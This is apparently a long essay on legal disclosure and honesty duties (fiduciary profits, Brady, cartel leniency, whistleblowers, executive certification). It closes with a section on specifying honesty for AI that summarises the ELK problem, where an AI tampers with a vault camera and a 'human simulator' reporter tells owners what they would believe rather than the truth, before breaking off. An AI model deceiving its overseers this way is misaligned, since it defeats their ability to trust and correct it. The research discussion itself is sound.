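Under Rule 11, lawyers who make a reasonable inquiry escape sanctions even if the claim turns out to be groundless. A much older rule of English law applies to fiduciaries, however careful or sincere they are. Fiduciaries are people, such as trustees and company directors, who must act loyally for someone else, called the principal. Any profit they make from their position belongs to the principal, unless the principal learned all the important facts and agreed to let them keep it. The court does not have to decide what the fiduciary believed. Francesco Costa lost because he knowingly misled his board, but a director who makes an unauthorized profit must hand it over even if he misled nobody.

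### A problem of proof

Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Keech v. Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease of a market's profits for a child. When the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, the trustee took it for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, found no fraud, but he ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and pay over his earnings from it. King admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be the only person in the world who could not have the lease, but he thought it "very obvious" what would happen otherwise. He did not spell it out, but Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, explains that a trustee who wanted the lease might not try hard enough to renew it for the child.

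A court would struggle to tell a half-hearted request from a sincere one. Lord Eldon, a later Lord Chancellor, based the rule in *Ex parte James* (1803) on this difficulty. A lawyer handling a bankruptcy had bought some of the bankrupt's property, and Eldon set the purchase aside without deciding whether the lawyer had cheated anyone. He wrote that courts must undo such purchases however honest the circumstances, because in most cases "no court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth". The lawyer may have known something about the property that other bidders did not, and he would be the main witness on that point.

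In *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942), the House of Lords applied the rule to directors who had helped their company. Regal owned a cinema and wanted to lease two more through a subsidiary. The landlord insisted that the directors guarantee the rent personally or that the subsidiary have £5,000 of paid-up capital. The directors refused to give guarantees and concluded that Regal could find only £2,000, so they bought shares in the subsidiary with their own money. They later sold the shares at a profit, and Regal, by then under new owners, sued. The Court of Appeal thought the directors' good faith was a sufficient answer, but the House of Lords ruled for Regal. One reason to hold the directors liable is that only they had judged that Regal could not afford the shares they then bought. The ruling did give the new owners what looks like an undeserved windfall, since they in effect got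 back part of the price they had paid for the company.

*Boardman v. Phipps* (1967) was harsher still. Boardman, the solicitor for a family trust, learned through his work that a textile company in which the trust held shares was badly run but had valuable assets. The trust had neither the money nor the legal power to buy more shares. Boardman and one of the trust's beneficiaries bought nearly all the remaining shares themselves, sold off parts of the business, and made large gains for the trust and themselves. Another beneficiary, with a 5/18 interest in the trust, sued for the same fraction of their profits. The House of Lords ruled for him three to two but granted the defendants a "liberal" allowance for their work and skill. Boardman could have kept his profit only by showing that the trustees had given informed consent.

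### Profits the fiduciary might have made honestly

Seven UK Supreme Court justices reconsidered these cases in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). Badri Patarkatsishvili, a wealthy Georgian businessman, died in 2008, leaving assets scattered and often hidden around the world. A firm run by Eugene Jaffe began recovering them for the family. Irakli Rukhadze, a director of the firm, and two colleagues decided to take over the work. They disparaged Jaffe to the family, resigned in May 2011, and later signed their own contract. Their net profit was $179 million. The trial judge let them keep 25% for their skill, effort and risk, and ordered them to pay the rest, about $134 million, plus interest.

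The three men argued that they should keep whatever they would have earned without the breach. They said they could have resigned before doing anything disloyal and won the same contract. Failing that, they wanted to keep half. The trial judge had found that if everyone had behaved properly, the parties would most likely have agreed to give the three men 50% of the profits.

All seven justices ruled against the fiduciaries. Lord Briggs, writing for four, held that the profits belong to the principal from the moment the fiduciary receives them. On this view the court is enforcing a duty to hand over someone else's money, so it doesn't matter what would have happened otherwise. He thought the rule exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and that the embarrassment of losing in court would deter them much less than losing the money. Many disputes also end in private arbitration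 or mediation, where fiduciaries risk little embarrassment.

Briggs denied that the rule had anything to do with the difficulty of working out what would have happened, since courts routinely do that when they award damages. But he also made an argument close to Eldon's, doubting that principals would pay for an expensive lawsuit if the result depended on hypothetical facts that the fiduciary was more likely to know.

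The other three justices reached the same result by different routes:

- Lord Leggatt *would* ask whether the fiduciary would have made the profit without the breach. Here the breach was taking an opportunity that belonged to the firm, and without it the three men would have earned nothing. Resigning earlier and then taking the same opportunity would have been the same wrong.
- Lord Burrows treated the payment as a remedy for disloyalty. He thought that letting fiduciaries point to a lawful route they had not taken would undermine the duty. He also accepted that fiduciaries may deceive themselves about their own honesty, a danger that a test of sincerity would miss.
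- Lady Rose had some sympathy for the three men. Rukhadze had dismissed the companies involved as "meaningless structures", and business people may not realize that a role they accept for tax reasons makes them fiduciaries. But Parliament had codified directors' duties in 2006 without relaxing the rule, so she left any change to Parliament.

Leggatt objected strongly to the deterrence argument. He compared it to Voltaire's joke about executing an admiral to encourage the others, and asked why, if deterrence were a proper aim, courts did not demand three times the profit. Robert Stevens, an Oxford lawyer, agrees with Briggs that loyalty itself requires the payment, but regrets that Briggs added deterrence as a purpose.

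Wilde criticizes the court for treating two different defenses as one. In the first, a fiduciary says he could have made the money lawfully, which is easy to say about almost anything. In the second, he proves on the balance of probabilities that he would have asked for consent and received it. Wilde thinks the court rejected the second, harder defense without examining it separately. The distinction is sound, but the second defense depends on what the fiduciary would have done, which is the kind of fact Eldon thought courts were bad at finding.

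### How consent rewards disclosure

Suppose a director can make £1 million from a deal, and the company would let the director keep half if asked. If courts let fiduciaries keep whatever the principal would have agreed to, a director who hides the deal keeps £1 million if nobody finds out and £500,000 if somebody does. Leaving aside legal costs and reputation, the director never does worse by hiding the deal than by asking.

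Under the strict rule, a director who is found out keeps nothing, so secrecy pays only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. The allowance for work weakens the incentive to disclose. If a director who is found out keeps 25%, and *q* is the chance of discovery, secrecy is worth 1 − 0.75*q* million pounds on average, which is more than half a million when *q* is below two thirds. Burrows suggested that courts should normally refuse an allowance for deliberate or cynical breaches, which would restore the 50% threshold.

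*Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, likewise argues that the strict rule encourages fiduciaries to make full disclosure and obtain consent. It is less favourable to the allowance, and disputes Briggs's view that uncertainty about the allowance's size strengthens the deterrent.

Leggatt's question about triple profits exposes a weakness in the strict rule. The rule makes a discovered profit easier to recover, but a director can still gain by hiding a profit that is unlikely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the secretive director in the example makes £900,000 on average. A court would have to demand five times the profit to make asking permission equally attractive.

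Consent also shifts the court's inquiry from what the fiduciary sincerely thought to what the principal had learned, which documents often show. In a Canadian case that reached London in 1952, a mining company's director named Gray had issued himself shares at an 80% discount and resold them. New directors settled with him and waived all claims, but he still had to hand over his profits because the company had not known the full facts when it settled. Gray argued that the directors were desperate for cash and would have settled anyway, but the judges called this "irrelevant speculation".

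### Must a fiduciary confess?

Fiduciaries who keep quiet about a conflict of interest normally lose only the defense of consent. Ho and Lee explain in *A Director's Duty to Confess* that silence is not a separate wrong. In *Item Software v. Fassihi* (2004), the English Court of Appeal went further and held that a director had a duty to report his own misconduct.

Fassihi was the sales and marketing director of Item Software. Thompsons' *Own up own up* notes that distributing software for another company, Isograph, was a major part of Item's business. While Item was negotiating for better terms, Fassihi urged its managing director to take a hard line and secretly tried to win the Isograph contract for himself. The talks failed, and Isograph ended the contract. According to Humphreys' *Director betrayed loyalty to his company*, the trial judge did not think Fassihi's misconduct had caused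 the talks to fail. But if the managing director had known about the misconduct, he would have been shocked into accepting Isograph's terms. Item could therefore recover for Fassihi's failure to disclose his misconduct, but not for the misconduct itself.

Lady Justice Arden based the duty to confess on a director's general duty to do what he considers, in good faith, to be best for the company. Fassihi could not reasonably have thought that Item was better off not knowing. The duty therefore depends on the director's belief, unlike the rule about profits. On Ho and Lee's reading, a director would not breach it by failing to mention something he did not realize the company needed to know.

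The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Bell v. Lever Brothers* (1931). According to the summary in *Item Software (UK) Ltd v Fassihi and Others*, Lever Brothers paid Bell, the chairman of a subsidiary, £30,000 to leave, and then discovered that he had been making secret profits. It could have dismissed him without paying anything, but the House of Lords let him keep the money because he had no duty to reveal his own wrongdoing. Arden read the decision as limited to its circumstances.

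Before *Fassihi*, another English decision had required a senior executive to report his subordinates' misconduct even though this would expose his own part in it. Oddly, an executive might therefore have had to confess to cheating with his team but not to cheating alone. *Fassihi* closed that gap for directors by requiring them to disclose even misconduct they committed alone. An Australian court refused to follow it in 2006, holding that fiduciary duties forbid disloyal acts but do not require positive acts such as disclosure.

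I would not expect many dishonest directors to obey a duty to confess.

The duty is more useful to a company that has already found out by other means, because it then has an extra claim, as Item did.

### Shareholder votes in Delaware

Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, only some disclosure duties depend on what directors believe. When directors ask shareholders to vote on a merger, they must disclose all material information within the board's control. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A judge can delay the vote until the directors correct an omission, even if it was an honest mistake.

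Directors' state of mind matters more when they are not asking shareholders for a vote. Under *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), shareholders who challenge a false statement made without asking for a vote must show that the directors knowingly misled them. State of mind also matters when shareholders seek damages, because most large companies' charters protect directors from paying for honest mistakes.

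Delaware also uses consent to reward disclosure. Under *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), judges will generally not second-guess a merger that disinterested shareholders approve in a fully informed and uncoerced vote, as long as no controlling shareholder had a conflict of interest. Directors who leave out a material fact lose this protection, so they have a reason to disclose awkward facts before the vote.

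### Prosecutors and the police file

American prosecutors also have a duty to disclose that applies even when they act in good faith. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said his companion had done the killing. His lawyer asked to see the companion's statements. The prosecutor showed him several but held back one in which the companion admitted the killing, and Brady received a death sentence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favorable to the defendant violates the right to a fair trial if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution". The Court's aim was to prevent unfair trials, and a trial is just as unfair if the prosecutor forgot the document.

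Later decisions removed the need for the defense to ask for the evidence. They also defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. Prosecutors must therefore predict before trial how much a document would matter. A prosecutor who sincerely believes the defendant is guilty will tend to think it matters little. That belief does not excuse withholding material evidence, but it still influences what the defense gets to see.

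*Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extended the duty to what the police know. Curtis Kyles had been convicted and sentenced to death in Louisiana for shooting a woman in a supermarket parking lot. The defense had never seen conflicting eyewitness descriptions or the shifting statements of an informant who might have been the killer. The state argued that prosecutors should not be responsible for evidence that the police had kept from them. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that prosecutors have a duty to learn of favorable evidence known to others working on the case for the government. Otherwise the police could control what the defense saw by controlling what the prosecutor saw. Glaxo had benefited from a similar gap between the people who knew and the person who owed the duty. Juries at Kyles's retrials could not agree on a verdict, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 1998.

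Intent becomes relevant again when the evidence no longer exists. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have cleared Larry Youngblood, who was accused of assaulting a child. The Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates the right to a fair trial only if the police acted in bad faith. The Court looked to intent because, as with deleted emails, nobody could say what the lost evidence would have shown. In 2000, newer DNA tests on the remaining evidence proved Youngblood innocent.

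Prosecutors' knowledge also matters when a witness lies. If they knowingly leave false testimony uncorrected, the defendant has to show only a reasonable likelihood that it could have affected the verdict, which is easier than meeting the *Brady* test. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial for Richard Glossip on this ground in 2025. His lawyers received notes showing what the prosecutors knew only in 2023, almost two decades after the trial. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) cites the case in a report that calls official misconduct the leading cause of wrongful death sentences.

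### Evidence that stays hidden

Under *Brady*, defendants do not have to prove that the prosecutor acted in bad faith, but they still have to find the concealed evidence. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) recorded 147 exonerations in 2024. Davis Vanguard's *Annual Report Reveals Trends in Exonerations, Misconduct, and Racial Disparities* (2025) reports that at least 104, or 71%, involved official misconduct, as did 79% of the 85 homicide cases. These figures include misconduct other than concealing evidence, such as witness tampering and perjury by officials. *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2020), by Samuel Gross and colleagues, found that officials had concealed favorable evidence in 44% of the registry's first 2,400 exonerations.

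That figure shows that concealment was common in known wrongful convictions, decades after the Supreme Court had made good faith irrelevant. It does not measure how often officials conceal evidence overall. Discovering a hidden document is one of the main ways to win an exoneration, so such cases are probably overrepresented, but nobody can count the documents still hidden.

Undisclosed evidence can take decades to discover. When Sandra Hemme was tried for murder in Missouri in 1985, the defense did not know about crimes that a local police officer named Holman had committed around the time of the killing. The Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes how the organization's investigation led to a petition in 2023, by which time almost all the physical evidence was gone. A judge overturned the conviction in 2024, after Hemme had spent 43 years in custody.

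A Louisiana prosecutor who was dying of cancer told a colleague in 1994 that he had hidden blood evidence in the case against John Thompson. The colleague said nothing for five years. An investigator found a laboratory report in 1999, weeks before Thompson's execution date. A jury awarded Thompson $14 million, but the Supreme Court overturned the award in 2011 because Thompson had not shown a pattern of similar violations by the prosecutor's office. Individual prosecutors are generally immune from such lawsuits, and Gross and colleagues found that they faced discipline in only about 4% of the exonerations involving their misconduct. The usual remedy is a new trial, which has little personal effect on the prosecutor.

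Some states make prosecutors open their files instead of choosing what to hand over. Texas passed such a law in 2013, after Michael Morton spent nearly 25 years in prison, wrongly convicted of murdering his wife. The prosecution had held back a report that the couple's young son had seen a different attacker. Under an open-file rule, a prosecutor who sincerely thinks a document is unimportant must still produce it. The defense still cannot see anything that the police never put in the file.

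## Rewards for confessing, informing and committing in advance

An open-file law cannot reveal what nobody wrote down, so lawmakers also try to reward people for coming forward. They can reduce penalties for people who confess, or pay those who inform on others. They can also let people commit themselves before they learn anything, so that what they find out later matters less.

### The price of a confession

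*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added confessions to the economic theory of law enforcement. Suppose a factory has secretly dumped waste, the fine is 1,000,000, and inspectors catch one such factory in ten. Staying silent costs the owner 100,000 on average, so the owner will confess if the penalty for confessing is at most 100,000.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of getting caught, *F* the fine and *r* the price of confessing. An offender who cares only about the average cost confesses if *r* is no more than *pF*, so breaking the rule costs the smaller of *r* and *pF*. If the law sets *r* equal to *pF*, it deters the same people as it did before anyone could confess. If *r* is higher, nobody confesses. If it is lower, every offender confesses, but the law deters fewer people. For example, if confessing costs 50,000, a factory that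 saves 80,000 by dumping waste comes out 30,000 ahead, although the original threat of a fine would have deterred it.

Confession makes enforcement less expensive. Suppose 1,000 factories dump waste and it costs 50,000 to trace each culprit. Without confessions, the inspectors spend 5 million to trace 100 factories and fine each one 1,000,000, collecting 100 million. If all 1,000 confess and pay 100,000 each, the state still collects 100 million and saves the 5 million. Kaplow and Shavell also point out that confessors swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one. People who dislike risk would pay somewhat more than 100,000 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000,000, so the law could set the fine for confessing slightly above 100,000.

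The inspectors must still be able to catch one in ten silent factories. If the state dismisses the inspectors because every factory is confessing, the factories will stop confessing.

A single price for confessing also fails to induce the best-hidden offenders to confess. An owner who sees only a 1% chance of getting caught will pay at most 10,000. This is a serious limit for duties that depend on knowledge, since a belief that someone never mentioned is extremely hard to detect. It also matters for attempts to train AI models to confess. Confessing can have other costs. If the factory's neighbors could sue for 300,000 after a confession, the owner would stay silent even if the state charged nothing.

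The timing of a discount for confessing matters as much as its size. Suppose investigators look into one factory in ten and always find any dumping there. If owners could wait until the investigators arrived, then confess and pay 100,000, the average cost of dumping would fall to 10,000. The discount therefore needs to end, or at least shrink, once an investigation starts.

The False Claims Act, under which whistleblowers sued SuperValu, has a discount of this kind. A court normally triples the government's losses, but it can reduce this to double for a company that reports its violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully, and does not know of any investigation. Leaving aside civil penalties and legal costs, a company gains by confessing only if it thinks its chance of getting caught otherwise is above two thirds. Officials can offer a larger discount in a settlement. The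 Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* mentions several settlements with lower penalties or multiples for companies that disclosed misconduct or cooperated.

### Cartels and the race to confess

Governments have the most experience rewarding confessions in cartel cases. A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors, usually to fix prices. Outsiders see only the prices, which may have an innocent explanation, but every member knows about the agreement. The US Justice Department has offered leniency to cartel members since 1978, but few companies applied at first. In August 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation had begun, extended it to employees who cooperated, and allowed it in some cases after an investigation had started. Applications rose from about one a year to about one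 a month.

Only one company can get immunity, so cartel members race to confess first. Suppose two companies each face a fine of 1,000,000, the authorities have a 10% chance of finding the cartel without a confession, and each company expects another 300,000 in profit if the cartel continues. If both stay silent, each expects to gain 200,000. If one confesses, it pays no fine but loses the future profit, and the other pays the full fine. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 500,000.

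A company that trusts its partner completely should therefore stay silent. But if *q* is the chance that the partner is about to confess, silence is better only when

200,000(1 − *q*) − 1,000,000*q* > −500,000*q*

which means that *q* must be below 2/7, or about 29%. A modest amount of distrust is enough to end the cartel.

Companies that expect to race each other to confess expect to pay 500,000 each, five times what they would expect to pay without leniency. This makes up for granting immunity free, which looks too generous by Kaplow and Shavell's standard because, with these numbers, a lone offender who confesses should pay 100,000.

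Nobody can count the cartels that remain secret, so a fall in prosecutions might only mean that cartels are hiding better. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) predicts that if leniency exposes existing cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should jump at first and then fall below their old level. Miller examined all the cartel charges that the Justice Department brought over 20 years and found this pattern around the 1993 leniency reform. Better hiding would not explain the initial jump. The later fall is weaker evidence, because the department was also turning to large international cartels, which take longer to investigate.

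Studies of Europe are less consistent. Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency program made collusion harder, but his data ended in 2003, soon after the Commission strengthened the program. In laboratory experiments, where researchers can see every cartel, leniency generally leads players to form fewer cartels and report more of them. In some experiments, the cartels that still form charge higher prices, perhaps because their members trust each other more.

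Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated that 80% to 90% of American leniency applications arrived after the Justice Department had already begun investigating. The theory predicts this, because an investigation raises both the chance of getting caught and the fear that a partner will confess. The timing also means that leniency has mostly helped officials prove cases they already suspected, though one confession can lead them to other cartels.

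Leniency does not stop all cartel members from reoffending. FREE Policy Briefs' *Repeat Offenders* cites Marvão's count of 89 multiple offenders among 510 cartel members that the European Commission fined from 1998 to 2014.

Leniency fails when cartel members trust one another and have little to fear from the authorities. It can also become less effective if officials spend so much time on confessions that they stop looking for cartels on their own. And a person who keeps a secret alone doesn't have to worry that someone else will confess first.

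### Paying informants

When people with guilty knowledge will not confess, someone near them may know enough to report them. An informant who sues under the False Claims Act, as SuperValu's whistleblowers did, files the lawsuit in secret and serves it only on the government. The government then has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the informant can continue alone. Successful informants typically receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

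Informants filed a record 1,297 such lawsuits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before. The Justice Department reported a record total of more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments for that year, over $5.3 billion of it from informants' lawsuits. Some of this money may never be collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* points out that the total includes judgments under appeal, among them one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen.

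Informants to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, send the agency a tip instead of suing. If the tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, they receive 10% to 30% of what the agency collects. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* puts total awards at $600 million in the 2023 fiscal year, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports a partial recovery to more than $158 million, across 65 awards, in the year to September 2026.

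The best-known evidence that rewards matter is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, which traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and informants can therefore sue for a reward under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The number of health care cases was small, and health care fraud may be easier for employees to notice, but a difference this large is hard to explain without the rewards. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered.

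Most informants suffered at work for speaking up. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure, or having their responsibilities changed.

These costs make rewards work better for large frauds. Suppose reporting will cost an employee $1 million in lost earnings, and the reward is 20% of triple the government's loss. For a $10 million fraud, the reward is $6 million, so reporting pays if the chance of success is above about 17%. For a $1 million fraud, the reward is only $600,000, so reporting does not pay even if success is certain.

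An informant also has to know something worth reporting. For example, only John Cheek knew whether he sincerely believed that wages were not income. And if a company limits what each employee knows, as Novopharm suspected Glaxo of doing, no single employee can report all the facts.

Rewards can tempt informants to wait while a fraud grows, because a larger fraud brings a larger payment. The SEC therefore reduces awards for unreasonable delay. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists eight such reductions that year, and four other awards reduced because the informants had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Reducing awards to participants is a compromise. People who helped commit a fraud often know most about it, but paying them in full might encourage people to join a fraud in order to report it.

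Informants who report too late get no reward. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. The SEC denied him a reward, and a federal appeals court upheld the denial.

Even a prompt and accurate informant may not be paid. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. Rewards also depend on how much money the agency collects. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in its latest fiscal year, down from $8.2 billion two years earlier, although one judgment accounted for more than half of the earlier total.

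### Weak claims

A reward for accusing people will attract some bad accusations. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. It can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people that year. The bar does not apply to people who send useless tips and never claim an award.

Weak lawsuits under the False Claims Act are expensive because the defendant has to answer them. During the Second World War, some people copied the government's criminal charges into lawsuits and claimed the reward. In response, Congress sharply reduced the rewards in 1943, and informants brought few cases until Congress raised the rewards again in 1986. The Act now restricts lawsuits that repeat public information, and courts can order informants to pay the defendant's legal costs if a claim is clearly frivolous.

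The government can also end a lawsuit over the informant's objection. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and sued over the scientific integrity of the trials. The government declined to join the case and later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be a heavy burden. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on November 13. This power helps filter out weak claims, but officials could also use it to stop a sound claim that embarrasses them.

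### Can private citizens sue for the government?

Informants' lawsuits face a constitutional challenge. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and others under the False Claims Act. A federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, dismissed the case in 2024. She reasoned that someone who sues for the United States exercises the power of a federal officer, and that the Constitution requires officers to be properly appointed. Her ruling was the first of its kind, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*.

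The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, unanimously reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. The judges did not consider informants officers because informants do not hold "continuing positions" (Crowell & Moring, *Next Stop, Supreme Court?*, 2026). Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

The court did not decide whether the lawsuits take away power that the Constitution gives to the president, and sent that question back to the trial court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Similar challenges, including one in the Janssen case, were pending in two other appeals courts in September. Three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the issue, as ArentFox Schiff's *Eleventh Circuit Reverses Zafirov* notes, and it takes four to accept a case. Informants can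 keep suing for now. If courts eventually rule these lawsuits unconstitutional, the government could still pay for tips, as the SEC does, but fraud victims would depend more on whether officials choose to act.

### Deciding before you know

Company executives receive much of their pay in shares and need to sell some of them. But American law forbids them to trade on important information that the public does not have, and they almost always have some. Since 2000, the SEC's Rule 10b5-1 has let them sell under a plan made in advance. The plan must fix the amounts, prices and dates of the sales, or a formula for them, and leave the executive no later influence over them. If the executive had no important private information when adopting the plan, the sales are lawful even if the executive learns bad news before they take place.

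A court then no longer has to ask what the executive knew at each sale, but it still has to ask what the executive knew when adopting the trading plan.

The original rule had two large gaps. It set no waiting period, so an executive could adopt a plan on Monday and sell on Tuesday. Executives could also cancel a plan after learning good news, because canceling is not a trade. Suppose a share trades at $50, and news the executive learns before the planned sale will move the price to $40 or $60 afterward, with equal probability. An executive who always follows the plan gets $50. One who cancels on good news gets $50 if the news is bad and keeps a share worth $60 if it is good, an average of $55.

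*Gaming the System* (2021), by David Larcker, Bradford Lynch and colleagues, examined more than 20,000 plans from 2016 to 2020 for signs of abuse. It identified three warning signs: a short delay between adopting the plan and the first sale, a plan with only one sale, and a sale before the company's next earnings announcement. Sales under such plans tended to come before falls in the share price, so the executives avoided losses. Luck would not produce this pattern over thousands of plans, but the pattern does not prove that any particular executive knew the bad news beforehand.

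The SEC changed the rule in December 2022. Directors and senior officers must now wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first sale, and up to 120 if the company has not yet reported its results for the quarter in which they adopted it. They must certify in the plan that they know of no important private information and are acting in good faith. The SEC also restricted overlapping and single-sale plans and required companies to disclose each quarter which directors and officers adopted or ended a plan.

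The certificate gives prosecutors a definite, dated statement to compare with the executive's emails, though they can win such cases without it. In 2024 a jury convicted Terren Peizer, the executive chairman of the health care company Ontrak, who had adopted trading plans in 2021 after learning that the company might lose its largest customer. Peizer began selling almost immediately and avoided losses of more than $12.5 million. The new waiting period would have prevented those early sales.

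It is not yet clear how much the 2022 changes reduced insiders' overall profits. The waiting period rules out quick sales under plans, so counting them would reveal little. It would be more useful to test whether planned sales still come before price falls, and whether executives have moved their best-timed sales outside the plans.

Waiting works only if the secret becomes public or goes out of date before the first sale. A manager who knows in January that a drug trial is going badly may still be the only one who knows in May. Executives also influence when their company announces bad news, so they could undermine a commitment to sell on a certain day by delaying an announcement until after the sale.

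### Signing for the accounts

The certificate in a trading plan resembles one that American chief executives have signed since 2002. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, based on their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate under the Act's criminal provision faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the violation is wilful.

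An executive who knows nothing can truthfully sign a statement "based on my knowledge." Congress therefore also required signers to certify that they have set up procedures to bring important information to their attention and have checked whether these procedures work. Like the British duty to search before buying insurance, this requirement makes it harder to stay uninformed on purpose.

Investors seem to have learned little from the first certificates, except perhaps about banks. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no significant market reaction, either to companies that certified or to those that failed to. Beverly Hirtle found that the share prices of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified, particularly at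 banks that were hard for outsiders to assess.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after 2002, companies manipulated their earnings less through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. Such decisions are harder to challenge because the resulting accounts can be accurate. The evidence cannot isolate the effect of the signature, since Congress also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to test their financial controls, and executives had just watched Enron collapse.

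There is little reason to think that signing a form makes people honest by itself. A famous 2012 paper reported that people were more truthful if they signed at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2020, the same researchers and others failed to reproduce the result in a larger experiment. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found that data from one of its experiments, on car insurance customers, had been fabricated.

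In the first major criminal test of the certificates, a jury in 2005 acquitted Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth. He had certified accounts that were part of a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy knew, but the defense said that subordinates had deceived him. Even with his signature on the certificates, prosecutors had to prove that he knew the accounts were false.

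Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley avoids that question. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and chief financial officer repay their bonuses and profits on share sales from the year after the company first published those accounts. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct.

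## Specifying honesty for an AI system

The jurors who acquitted Richard Scrushy had to decide whether he knew that HealthSouth's accounts were false, but nobody doubted that he was capable of knowing it. People who write a duty of honesty for an AI system can't assume that the system is capable of knowing things, so they have to say what counts as an internal state of the system and what an honest report of one would be.

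After asking an AI system whether a bridge is safe, a user might ask how confident it is or whether it has left anything out. These follow-up questions are about the system itself rather than the world, and the answers can be wrong in two ways. The system may misreport what it represents about itself, which is dishonest, or it may represent itself inaccurately, as people do when they sincerely misjudge their own motives. A duty of honesty covers only the first error.

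### The diamond and the camera

Most of the theory concerns questions about the world, which are simpler. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. For each plan it considers, the system predicts what a camera in the vault will show, and the owners judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some plans could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. But to predict that a camera will still show a diamond after being tampered with, the system must represent the tampering in some form. The problem is how to train the system to tell its owners about the tampering.

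An obvious method is to add a part called a reporter, which draws on the system's internal computations to answer questions. The owners train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the right answers, and hope that it will also answer hard questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- A *direct translator* converts what the system represents into human terms. If the system records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
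- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

In the easy cases both reporters give the same answers, so they get the same score. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. Then the translator says the diamond is gone, and the simulator says it is still there. If the owners sometimes mislabel the easy cases, the simulator will reproduce their mistakes, so training will favor it.

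The human simulator is like an executive who reads only the file that the auditors will see and writes the report that the auditors would write from that file. The auditors can't find anything wrong with the report, no matter what else the executive knows.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposed remedy, rewarding reporters whose answers change with the system's internal state. A simulator that looks only at the video would do badly on this measure. But a simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video, and describe that. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without being any more honest.

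### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Friedl and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem in June 2026. They describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and give the AI system its own model of them. An honest answer is the value that the system's model makes most probable, given what the system observes. During training, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

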